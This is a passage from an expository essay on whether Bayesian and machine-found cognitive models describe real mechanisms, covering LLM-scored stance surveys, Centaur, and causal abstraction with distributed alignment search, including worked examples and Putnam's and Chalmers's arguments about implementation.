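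Bayesian researchers don't always keep to that restriction. In a 2006 paper that Zednik and Jäkel quote, Wei Ji Ma, Pouget and others reason that because people perform near-optimal Bayesian inference in many tasks, neurons must represent probability distributions and combine them roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. This infers a claim about neurons directly from weak equivalence. Their proposal for how neurons could do this is more useful, because other researchers can test it.

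Colombo and Seriès defend instrumentalism about the Bayesian models of their time. They argue that Ernst and Banks started from general ideas about combining information and weren't trying to describe a mechanism, so their model is a tool for predicting what people do. But Colombo and Seriès think we could learn that the brain is Bayesian if such models also made good predictions about neural mechanisms.

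The philosopher Michael Rescorla defends realism in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024). He argues that when a Bayesian model explains behavior well, we have good reason to believe that it describes real mental states at least approximately. The brain couldn't list a probability for each of infinitely many possible distances, so Rescorla expects it to encode the probabilities implicitly, for example in the firing of many neurons or by drawing samples. This weakens the confidence studies as evidence against his view, because some sampling models that Xue and Rahnev don't count as explicit uses of Bayes' rule could still involve real priors by Rescorla's standard.

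The philosopher Ned Block objects that a system can behave as if it were Bayesian without representing any probabilities. He cites a study in which pea plants adjusted their root growth to both the mean and the variance of the nutrients in different pots. Rescorla agrees that pea plants don't have beliefs about nutrients. But he replies that nobody has a detailed Bayesian model of the plants, whereas the Bayesian model of motion perception explains a range of illusions and makes accurate numerical predictions. Physicists don't give up on subatomic particles just because the world might only behave as if there were such particles, and he thinks psychologists should likewise keep the Bayesian model until there is a detailed rival.

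Rescorla also argues from changes in people's priors. In one experiment, people reproduced distances they had traveled in virtual reality, and their estimates drifted toward the average distance in that session. They got almost no feedback, so they couldn't have learned this from rewards. A realist can explain the drift by saying that people updated a prior. Rescorla says that instrumentalists have no principled explanation for it.

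That seems too strong for this experiment. Someone who mixes each new distance with a running average of earlier ones, in fixed proportions, would show the same drift. The argument is stronger where people adjust the weight they give to experience when its variability changes. A system that does this must have some internal state that tracks the variability and affects the estimate. That state would play much of the causal role of a prior variance, even if the system never applied Bayes' rule.

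Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, question whether the lack of rivals should count for so much. Mathematicians have developed other ways to represent uncertainty, such as ranges of probabilities instead of single values, but Bayesian researchers hardly ever discuss them. Colombo and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer the Bayesian approach partly for convenience, since statistics and machine learning supply many ready-made Bayesian tools. If nobody has looked hard for rivals, their absence is weak evidence. But Rescorla can reasonably ask for a rival model of how people judge distances, which a different mathematics of uncertainty doesn't provide by itself.

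Zednik and Jäkel prefer to use Bayesian models as a source of hypotheses about mechanisms. In their example, Anderson had by 1990 turned to asking what the best solution to a mental task would be, leaving the mechanism open. He proposed an optimal way to sort objects into categories and a step-by-step algorithm for approximating it. Later researchers borrowed two more algorithms from statistics and compared all three with people's behavior. They favored one called a particle filter, which keeps a limited number of hypotheses instead of a complete list of possibilities with their probabilities, and updates them as each object arrives.

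The choice of algorithm can also change what a good fit means, as suggested by the title of Bonawitz and Griffiths (2026), *Considering psychological mechanisms can change the interpretation of Bayesian models*. In an algorithm that Elizabeth Bonawitz, Griffiths and others described in 2014, for example, the learner holds one hypothesis at a time, keeps it while it predicts well, and otherwise draws a new one at random in proportion to its probability. If Bayes' rule gives one explanation a probability of 70%, about 70% of a group of such learners will choose it. The group's answers match the Bayesian calculation, though each person has only one explanation in mind. To detect this, a psychologist has to examine how each person's successive answers depend on one another.

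### What authors say about their models

Critics and defenders disagree about what Bayesian researchers believe, so Eyup Engin Kucuk, Maeve Burwell and Ömer Dağlar Tanrikulu at the University of New Hampshire tried to measure it. For *What do Bayesian models explain?*, presented at the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP) conference in 2026, they collected 6,941 statements about Bayesian models from 211 articles. Language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored each statement for realism and instrumentalism. Based on their average scores, 160 articles (75.8%) leaned instrumentalist, 39 (18.5%) leaned realist, and 12 were mixed.

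Stance varied more within articles (standard deviation of realism scores 20.8) than between them (14.7), so only about a third of the variance came from differences between articles. Some of the variation within articles may be scoring error, which affects single statements more than article averages. Mixing the two stances isn't necessarily inconsistent, because authors may take one part of a model literally and treat another as a convenience.

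To check the scoring, an expert rated 250 statements from 15 articles by hand, and the researchers set aside a fifth of them for testing. They measured agreement on categories with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For realism, alpha was 0.65 for Google's Gemini, 0.63 for Anthropic's Claude and 0.58 for OpenAI's model. All three are below about 0.67, the minimum Krippendorff suggested for drawing even tentative conclusions. Agreement on the numerical scores was better, with a correlation measure of 0.90 for Claude and 0.70 for OpenAI's model. Because only one expert rated the statements, nobody knows how well two people would have agreed.

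Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) describe a later version of the method in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*. They raised the alpha to 0.74 on 50 held-out statements and applied the new instructions to 6,858 statements from 210 articles. They describe the field as weakly realist with an instrumentalist tilt, which differs from the conference result mostly in labelling. Their "Weak Realist" category covers realism scores from 11 to 27 out of 100, well on the instrumentalist side of the scale, and 68% of the statements fell into it.

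Their instructions also put statements that only describe or apply a model into this category. An author who says nothing about mechanisms therefore scores as largely instrumentalist, even without denying that the model describes one. The two scores must add up to 100, so the method can't separate black-box models from instrumentalist ones, a distinction that Williams and Drayson insist on. The headline figures probably overstate how many authors would reject a mechanistic reading if asked.

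A comparison between fields is more trustworthy because both are scored the same way. Articles on perception and movement averaged 39.2 on realism, while those on higher-level thought averaged 30.4. This fits the fact that researchers who study perception can more often look for the relevant neurons.

### Models found by machine

Researchers built the models described so far from theories they already had in mind. They can now have a computer search for models that predict behavior, which often improves the predictions but makes Anderson's problem harder to ignore.

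In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Pablo Samuel Castro and his colleagues had a language model write short computer programs to predict the choices of people, rats and fruit flies. The subjects repeatedly chose between options and learned from the rewards. The system fitted each program to the choices, kept the programs that predicted best, and gave them to the language model to improve. For all three species, the search found programs that predicted choices better than the best models scientists had designed by hand.

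Researchers can read these programs line by line, which is an advantage over a large neural network. But the animal doesn't necessarily use the same variables as the program. Suppose one program keeps a value for the left option and another for the right, adds 0.1 to an option's value whenever it pays off, and chooses according to the difference. A second program keeps only the difference, adding 0.1 after a reward on the left and subtracting 0.1 after a reward on the right. The two programs always make identical predictions, although the first stores two values and the second stores one. The search selects programs that predict well, so it can't be used to determine which of the two the rat resembles. Castro and his colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about cognition and didn't test them by changing anything inside an animal.

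In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar trained networks with one to four units to predict the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, so it can carry information from one choice to the next. These networks were small enough to understand completely, and they often predicted choices better than standard cognitive models and about as well as much larger networks.

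When the network has only one unit, a researcher can plot everything it does. For each current level of preference, the plot shows how much a reward or its absence changes the preference at the next step. The number of units in the smallest network that predicts well also gives an estimate of the minimum number of quantities an animal must track to behave as it does. The animal may track more, just as the two-value program does. The plots therefore describe the network's mechanism exactly, but any conclusion about the animal's mechanism is still an inference from its choices.

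The largest model of this kind is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and his colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. When tested on people left out of the training data, Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for specialized cognitive models (average prediction errors of 0.44 and 0.56). It also predicted choices well when the experimenters changed the story around a task or altered its structure.

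Binz and his colleagues found that Centaur's activations predicted brain scans of people doing similar tasks better than the original Llama's did. This is evidence that Centaur and people represent some of the same information, but not that they go through the same steps.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and another group of colleagues reported that Centaur could recall a list of 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. A model of human memory should fail where people fail. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur was using the instructions at all by replacing the description of a task with an order always to answer J. A person who understood this would have answered J, but Centaur went on predicting the choices that people had made under the original instructions. In these cases it was probably relying on regularities in the record of earlier choices.

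Both results count strongly against treating Centaur as a model of how people follow instructions or remember digits. They don't make its predictions less accurate on ordinary experiments, and a psychologist could still use it to find patterns that existing theories miss. Centaur's weights are public, so researchers could also test its inner process by intervening on it.

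## Causal abstraction as a test of mechanism

Anyone with a network's weights can intervene on its inner states, but an intervention tests a symbolic description only if we have specified which states stand for which values and what the description predicts when one of them changes. The theory of causal abstraction makes these requirements exact. It treats the network as a detailed causal model of a process and the description as a simpler model of the same process. The test is whether matching interventions on the two models have matching effects.

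### Two routes to the same answer

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism. A mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. In the carry rule, for example, the carry depends on the two units digits, and the tens digit of the answer depends on the two tens digits and the carry. Given an input, we can compute the variables' values in order. Geiger, Harding and Icard write Run(M) for the resulting values in a model M.

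A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If an engineer holds the carry at 1, the carry no longer depends on the units digits, but the later steps still use it as before. An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that takes its constant from a run on another input. The input being processed is the base, and the input that supplies the value is the source.

Let L be the low-level model, such as an adding machine or a network, and H the high-level model, such as the carry rule. Two translations connect them. The first, τ, turns a state of L into a state of H, for instance by reading "switch up" as "carry = 1". The second, ω, turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H, so that pushing the switch up becomes setting the carry to 1. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

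τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L_i is L with the intervention in place. In words, we can intervene on the machine, let it finish and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and work out the rule on paper, and we have to get the same answer both ways. With 23 + 45 typed into the carrying machine and the carry held at 1, both routes give 78. Typing in a sum also counts as an intervention, on the input variables, so the condition includes getting ordinary sums right.

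Most useful descriptions ignore some distinctions. H is a constructive abstraction of L if we can match each variable of H to its own non-overlapping group of L's variables, with a rule that turns the group's values into a value of the matching variable, so that the condition above holds. Some of L's variables may belong to no group. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show that any such abstraction can be built by dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one.

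### A network small enough to check by hand

Psychologists sometimes test abstract thought by showing two pairs of objects and asking whether both pairs have the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do this with the help of symbols, and some researchers have argued that the task requires a symbolic architecture.

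The obvious symbolic account is a circuit with three steps. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand that does the same task. It has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1 for now. Its first layer has two units for each pair. For the first pair they are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. At most one of them can be positive, and they add up to the difference a = |x₁ − x₂|. The other two units do the same for b = |x₃ − x₄|. The next layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and the output combines these four numbers:

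output = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

Zero means "same relation", and anything above zero means "different relation".

To compare the network with the circuit, we group the first pair's two units as B₁ and read them as "match" when they are equal. We do the same with the second pair's units, which we call B₂. We leave the next layer out of the comparison and read an output of zero as C = 1.

With (0,0,1,0) as the base input, a = 0 and b = 1, so the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, or "different relation". This is correct because only the first pair matches. A source input that begins (1,0), whatever its second pair, gives the first two hidden units the values 1 and 0. Pasting these values into the base run makes a = 1 while b stays at 1, so the output is ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0, or "same relation". In the circuit, the corresponding swap changes B₁ from 1 to 0. B₂ was already 0, so C becomes 1, which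 also means "same relation".

| a | b | Network's output | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These four rows cover every possible swap, because swapping the first pair's units changes only a, and swapping the second pair's changes only b. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked a larger version with three shapes as the objects, each coded by two random numbers. That gives 81 inputs, 6,561 swaps for each of the two variables, and 531,441 ways to swap both at once. The network and the circuit agreed every time when they ran the check by program.

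All these swaps use values that the network produces on some input. With other values, the network and the circuit can disagree. For example, no input makes both of the first pair's units 1. If we set them both to 1, they are equal, so our reading rule gives "match". But the network adds them to get a = 2. If the second pair match, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, or "different relation", while the circuit gives "same". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the reading rule undefined for values that no input produces. The circuit therefore correctly describes the states the network can get into by itself, but not other states.

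It is also correct only for some inputs. Suppose the inputs can be any real numbers, and both pairs are unequal, with a larger than b. Before the final ReLU, the output is

(a − b) − 0.99(a + b) = 0.01a − 1.99b,

which is positive when a is more than 199 times b. On the input (200,0,1,0), for example, the output is 2 − 1.99 = 0.01. The network answers "different relation" although neither pair match. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 moves the limit to 1,999 but doesn't remove it. The first-layer units were holding the *size* of each difference all along. With inputs of 0 and 1, the size of a difference can't be distinguished from the fact that there is one, so the circuit passed every test.

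### Recoding before grouping

A hand-built network can keep each variable in its own units, but training has no reason to. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can hide a match that is really there. Their example is a tiny network that decides whether p and q are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units are, to two decimal places,

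h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so it is always right.

The symbolic account has one variable for p and another for q. Suppose h₁ is the variable for p. The base input is p = 0, q = 1, and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. After we swap the source's h₁ into the base run, the account predicts "true". But the source's h₁ (0.60) and the base's h₂ (0.94) add up to only 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

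The trouble is that each unit mixes p with q, because the pair (h₁, h₂) is (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back, swap the first coordinate and rotate them forward again, the network gets exactly the activations it would have had for p = 1, q = 1, and outputs "true". Every other swap also works when done this way. The network does encode both variables, each as a direction in the space of activations rather than as a single unit.

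In Geiger, Harding and Icard's account of what it takes to implement an algorithm, we may first recode the system's low-level variables, as long as the recoding loses no information, and then group them. A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system under some recoding from a suitable class.

Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm depends heavily on which recodings the "suitable class" includes. Consider a circuit for the same-relation task that computes D₁, whether the first pair match, and D₂, the final answer, directly from all four inputs, then copies D₂ to the output. It never compares the second pair separately. But D₁ equals D₂ exactly when the second pair match, so we can recode D₁ and D₂ as B₁ and B₂ without losing information. To set B₁ to 0 in this circuit, we would have to hold D₁ at 0 and also rewire D₂ to report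 whether the second pair differ. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to count this as implementation, but they allow that calling it the same algorithm may explain little. Rotations are a much narrower class of recodings. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that with unrestricted recodings, almost any network implements almost any algorithm that does its task, so some limit is needed in practice.

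### Scoring a partial match

Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. To calculate it, researchers draw many pairs of base and source inputs, make the same swap in the network and the algorithm, and count how often their outputs match. If the source is always the same as the base, a swap changes nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy.

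The network for "p and q" has only 16 pairs of base and source inputs, so we can test them all. When we treat h₁ as the variable for p, without rotating, the network gives the predicted answer in 15 of them (94%), even though this grouping mixes up the variables. Swapping values at a place the network doesn't use would still score 12 out of 16, because the algorithm predicts no change in 12 cases. Only the other four swaps test whether the variable does anything. Of those four, swapping h₁ gives the predicted answer in three, swapping the unused place in none, and swapping the rotated coordinate in all four.

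An interchange accuracy of 90% means that nine out of ten of the sampled swaps had the predicted result. It doesn't mean that 90% of the network works as described, or that the algorithm is right about 90% of the time on other inputs. We would also want to know what swaps at an irrelevant place in the network would score, and whether the failures are random or have something in common, such as the algorithm being wrong about every sentence with a negation.

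*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats a score of 100% as exact abstraction and any lower score as approximate abstraction to that degree. This convention is convenient, but a perfect score on a sample doesn't rule out failures outside that sample. The general definition in *Causal Abstraction* is more flexible. It requires a measure of how far apart two outcomes are, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic to summarize the results.

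The choice of statistic can matter a good deal. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give the example of a rule that approximates ordinary addition by adding only multiples of ten. For 27 + 45 it adds 20 and 40 to get 60, whereas the true sum, rounded down to a multiple of ten, is 70. For whole numbers from 0 to 99, the rule is wrong by ten whenever the units carry, which is 45% of the time. Its average error is 4.5, its worst error is 10, and it is exactly right on 55% of sums. An average error of 4.5 might be acceptable for estimating a total, but the 45% error rate is more useful for finding out whether the machine carries.

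An approximate description can still be preferable to an exact one. We could describe the same-relation network exactly by saying that it compares two differences and answers "different" if one is more than 199 times the other. On that description, its answer to (200,0,1,0) is correct. If we say instead that it checks whether both pairs show the same relation, the description is simpler and we can call that answer an error. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that we can say a system *mis*represents something only if we sometimes prefer the less accurate description. That seems right to me for tasks a network was trained to do, but we need some other reason for the preference than interchange accuracy, since the exact description would always score higher on it.

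### Learning the rotation

In the two-unit network, we could see that we needed to rotate the activations by 20 degrees. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, too many to find the rotation by eye. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns the rotation from examples.

The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and how many dimensions each variable may occupy. The method then runs the network on a base and a source, rotates both sets of activations, and copies the chosen dimensions from the source to the base. It rotates the result back, lets the network finish, and compares the output with the algorithm's prediction. It adjusts the rotation to make the predicted output more likely, and repeats this with many other pairs. The network's weights don't change. In symbols, the new activations are

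r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source,

where the rows of Q are the directions assigned to the variable. QᵀQ picks out the part of the activations along those directions, and I − QᵀQ keeps everything else. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method so that it also learns how many dimensions a variable needs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that had learned the same-relation task from examples. Each object was a random vector. The networks always answered correctly, including on objects they had never seen. With a learned rotation, interchange accuracy for the circuit with both B₁ and B₂ reached 100% in the first hidden layer.

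Without a rotation, no assignment tested came close. A search that assigned blocks of neighboring units to each variable got 60%, and the assignment of units closest to the learned rotation got 73%, in a task where guessing gets about 50%. The search can't have been exhaustive, since it missed the assignment that scored 73%. Still, we should expect assignments without a rotation to fall short, because training only requires that later weights can use the information, and they can use it just as well when it is spread across several units.

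The method doesn't find every algorithm the researcher proposes. When they tried a variable for the identity of the first object, accuracy never rose above 55%. They also looked for that identity inside the directions for "the first pair match" and found no sign of it, which suggests that those directions hold the relation and not the objects. (The scores are the best of three attempts, on the swaps used to learn the rotation, so they may be slightly flattering.)

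A circuit with only B₁, and everything else computed in one step, scored 99%. Dropping B₂ from the full circuit gives this smaller one, so the two are compatible, but the result shows that passing the test doesn't single out one description. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call a match with a proposed algorithm necessary but not sufficient for saying that the model implements it. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, users of the method assume that a good match is sufficient.

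Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran the method on untrained networks with random weights, which did no better than chance at the task. No rotation improved interchange accuracy in small networks, but interchange accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there was enough random structure for the search to find a match. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of a mechanism if the same search fails on an untrained network of the same size.

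### When a variable is really two words

A perfect score can mislead, as a language example shows. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differ by one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction, so not playing instruments entails not playing sitars, but not the other way round.

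A short program solves the task by working out whether the first word entails the second, checking for a negation, and reversing the answer if there is one. Distributed alignment search aligned both variables, entailment and negation, with representations in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, with an interchange accuracy of 100%.

They then searched within the directions they had found for "the first word entails the second", and found that these split almost perfectly into one part for each word. Swapping a word's identity within these directions had the predicted effect 97–98% of the time. At this point, the network seems to store *taxi* and *car* rather than the fact that one entails the other.

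The adding machines show how this can happen. Suppose we can see only the tens digit of the display, and the place we think holds the carry actually holds both units digits. When we paste in its contents from 27 + 45 while the machine is adding 23 + 45, the tens digit changes from 6 to 7, just as it would if we had pasted in a carry of 1. The full display would have revealed our mistake by showing 72 instead of 78. BERT's output in this task is a single yes-or-no judgment, so it is unlikely to reveal a mistake of this kind.

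The program is still a causal abstraction of BERT, because the definition allows many pairs of words to be merged into one value, "entails". But the claim that BERT has computed the entailment by layer nine is stronger, and the second search is evidence against it. The same-relation networks passed that search, so the claim that they compute an abstract relation is better supported.

### Predicting when a model will be right

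If a description identifies the mechanism behind a network's correct answers, it should help us predict when the network will go wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used distributed alignment search to locate variables in the model using familiar inputs, then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the answer but made the model less accurate.

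One task was the "John and Mary" completion described earlier, where the right answer is "Mary". The algorithm has a variable for the position of the right name, here "second". Huang and colleagues use a method they call counterfactual simulation to predict whether the model will get a new sentence right. They copy the activations for this variable from the new sentence into other sentences that the model is known to handle correctly. In "Alice and Bob went to the park, and Bob gave a ball to", the answer should then change from "Alice" to "Bob". If such swaps usually produce the expected answer, they predict that the model will get the new sentence right.

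They compared counterfactual simulation with the model's own confidence and with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict from activations whether an answer is right. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the names came from another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, against at most 0.767 for confidence.

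In another task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two amounts. A probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.955 on familiar questions, better than counterfactual simulation at 0.907. When the currency format changed, for instance from dollars to lira, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. The probe had presumably learned a feature that correlated with right answers in dollars but had little to do with comparing prices.

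Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of ten such changes across five tasks. It improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

Some of this advantage may come from running the model many times on different sentences, rather than from finding the right variable. A fairer test uses the same kind of probe on the located variable and on activations outside it. With names from another language, the probe scored 0.806 on the located variable and 0.541 on the other activations, which favors the mechanism. When the sentences were rephrased instead, the order reversed, with 0.665 for the located variable and 0.749 for the rest. The located variables did better in most of the other comparisons.

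The method also works less well where researchers know less about the mechanism. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the algorithm describes little more than how the model picks an option. On familiar MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, lower than the 0.810 for the model's confidence.

Places with higher interchange accuracy generally gave better predictions, until accuracy came close to 100%. Some early layers had nearly perfect interchange accuracy but predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Similarly, the machine can compute the carry correctly and still give a wrong answer if it then misreads the tens digits. When two places have about the same interchange accuracy, Huang and colleagues recommend preferring the one that better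 predicts the model's behavior.

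## Can every network be said to run every algorithm?

Distributed alignment search lets a researcher rotate a network's activations before matching them to an algorithm's variables. A rotation is a simple recoding, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows much more complex ones. Philosophers faced the same problem decades ago when they asked what makes a physical object a computer.

### The rock and the wall

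In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that if the standard for running a program is loose enough, ordinary objects run every program. His argument, which concerns programs that take no input, goes roughly as follows:

1. An object runs a program if we can match its physical states to the program's states so that, over some period, the matched states follow each other in the order the program requires.
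2. An ordinary object, such as a rock, is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings keep affecting it.
3. So we can match the rock's state at each moment to whatever state the program would be in at that moment.
4. So the rock runs the program, and by the same reasoning it runs every other program.

For example, we could call the rock's state at noon "adding 7 and 5", its state a second later "carry is 1", and its state a second after that "answer is 72". Under these labels, the rock has added 27 and 45. Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of having the right functional organization, such as a program. If a rock runs every program, functionalism implies that it has every kind of mind.

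John Searle made a similar argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He assumed that an object runs a program if some pattern of changes in the object has the same structure as the program. He reasoned that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. So the wall was running WordStar, and a big enough wall would run any program. Searle concluded that computation is something observers ascribe to objects, not a physical feature of them.

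David Chalmers replied to Putnam in *Does a rock implement every finite-state automaton?* (1996). The rock's labels cover only what the rock did. If someone types 23 + 45 into the carrying machine instead of 27 + 45, the carry stays at 0, but the labels don't specify what the rock would have done with a different sum. Chalmers therefore required a system that implements a program to make the right transition from every state the program could be in, including those it never reaches.

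Chalmers found that this requirement was still too weak. A rock with a clock and a dial attached can meet it for any program without input, because each setting of the dial starts a new series of states, which we can match to the states that the program never reached. He therefore also required the object to have a separate part for each component of the program's state, and these parts to affect one another as the components do. The table machine shows why this matters, because it responds correctly to every sum even though no part of it corresponds to the carry.

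### A map that contains the algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard present causal abstraction as a precise version of Chalmers's idea. It requires parts and the right response to interventions, but it also allows recoding. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues, proves that unlimited recoding makes it trivial again.

The theorem concerns alignment maps, the functions that say which inner states of a network correspond to which values of an algorithm's variables. An unrestricted map may recode each layer in any way that loses no information. The interventions are the usual swaps, using values that the network can produce itself. The theorem then says that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network for that task, provided that:

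- the possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one, as texts and digital images can;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible answer;
- the network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer;
- the network solves the task.

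A function that turns negative numbers into zero can erase differences between inputs. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights still meets the condition that different inputs produce different activations, if we ignore rounding. They also ran a small trained network on 1.28 million inputs, ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

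A slightly modified table machine illustrates the proof. Suppose the table's entries are numbered, so that the entry for 23 + 45 is number 2345, and a pointer slides along them. The machine displays the answer from the entry nearest the pointer. Typing in a sum always moves the pointer to a whole number, so the positions in between never occur in normal use.

We describe each position by two coordinates, "the carry" and "everything else", and give position 2345 the value 2345 for both. Either coordinate alone identifies the sum, so we can work out the carry from the first one. For example, 2345 means a carry of 0, because 3 + 5 is less than ten, and 2745 means a carry of 1. To swap in the carry from 27 + 45, we change the coordinates from (2345, 2345) to (2745, 2345). No sum produces this combination, so we are free to choose which pointer position it stands for. The carry rule predicts a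 display of 78, so we choose an unused position near an entry with that answer, such as 3345.2, which is next to 33 + 45. If we do the same for every other combination, the table machine passes every swap of "the carry".

A network has plenty of unused positions, because its activations can take any value and a tiny change in them usually doesn't affect the answer. Sutter and colleagues carry out this construction one layer at a time.

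The table machine still does no carrying. We did it when we worked out what the display should show, and then stored the result in the map.

### Maps learned from examples

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. Geiger, Harding and Icard find this somewhat reassuring. They write that Sutter and colleagues found the maps "strikingly difficult" to identify, and that even multi-layered reversible neural networks could not learn them. The results Sutter and colleagues report only partly support this.

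Sutter and colleagues compared linear maps, like those used in distributed alignment search, with non-linear maps made from reversible networks. On the same-relation task, the linear maps closely matched the two-comparison circuit in the early layers of a trained network, but matched it much less well in the third. The non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in all three layers. They also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would get about 50%.

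They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the "John and Mary" completion task. The algorithm had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Yet non-linear maps achieved 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size, down to 31 million parameters. The maps also matched the algorithm to the small trained models that had failed to learn the task, though less accurately.

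This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. It is possible because interchange accuracy is measured only on swaps. Each swap changes the activations, so the map can push the model toward the right name. If the source and the base are the same sentence, a reversible map restores the original activations and the model gives its usual wrong answer. So, strictly speaking, the algorithm isn't an abstraction of these models under any map. Comparing interchange accuracy with ordinary accuracy is enough to identify such models.

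That comparison doesn't help with networks that do the task by a different method. A café could describe its lunch deal as "soup and bread, or bread and cheese" or as "bread, and either soup or cheese". Both descriptions allow the same lunches but have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues built one of these two kinds of algorithm into a network's second layer by training the network to respond correctly to interventions. They then tested the network for both.

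| Built into the network | Tested for | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and bread, or bread and cheese | The same | about 100% | about 100% |
| Soup and bread, or bread and cheese | Bread, and either soup or cheese | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| Bread, and either soup or cheese | The same | about 100% | about 100% |
| Bread, and either soup or cheese | Soup and bread, or bread and cheese | about 65% | about 100% |

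Here we know what the right answer is, and only the linear maps find it.

Some maps were hard to learn. For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object in the same-relation task, every kind of map stayed near 50% accuracy. A non-linear map could memorize 1,000 swaps with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million swaps it didn't get above 55% even on the ones it was trained on. The network still contained the object's identity, but only in very small differences. The closest examples with different relations were about twice as far apart as the closest examples with the same relations in the input, and about 45 times as far apart by the third layer. The map also failed on one of five retrained versions of the largest Pythia model, perhaps for lack of tuning. These failures fit Geiger, Harding and Icard's description, but most of the non-linear maps in the paper succeeded, including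 many that should have failed.

### A comparison made too early

We can test our intuitions on a much smaller case, Geiger, Harding and Icard's M*, which is the second circuit for the same-relation task from the previous section. Its variable D₁ represents whether the first pair match, and D₂ is already the final answer. We can recode D₁ and D₂ as the original circuit's B₁ and B₂.

Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so both circuits answer "different". In the original circuit, setting B₁ to 0 changes the answer to "same". In M*, setting D₁ to 0 doesn't change the answer, because D₁ isn't connected to the output. To change it, we also have to rewire D₂.

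If M* doesn't run the original circuit, as many people will feel, the reason can't be that we have to rewrite two functions to set one variable. The rotation that revealed p and q in the previous section's two-unit network also changes both units at once, by amounts that depend on the input.

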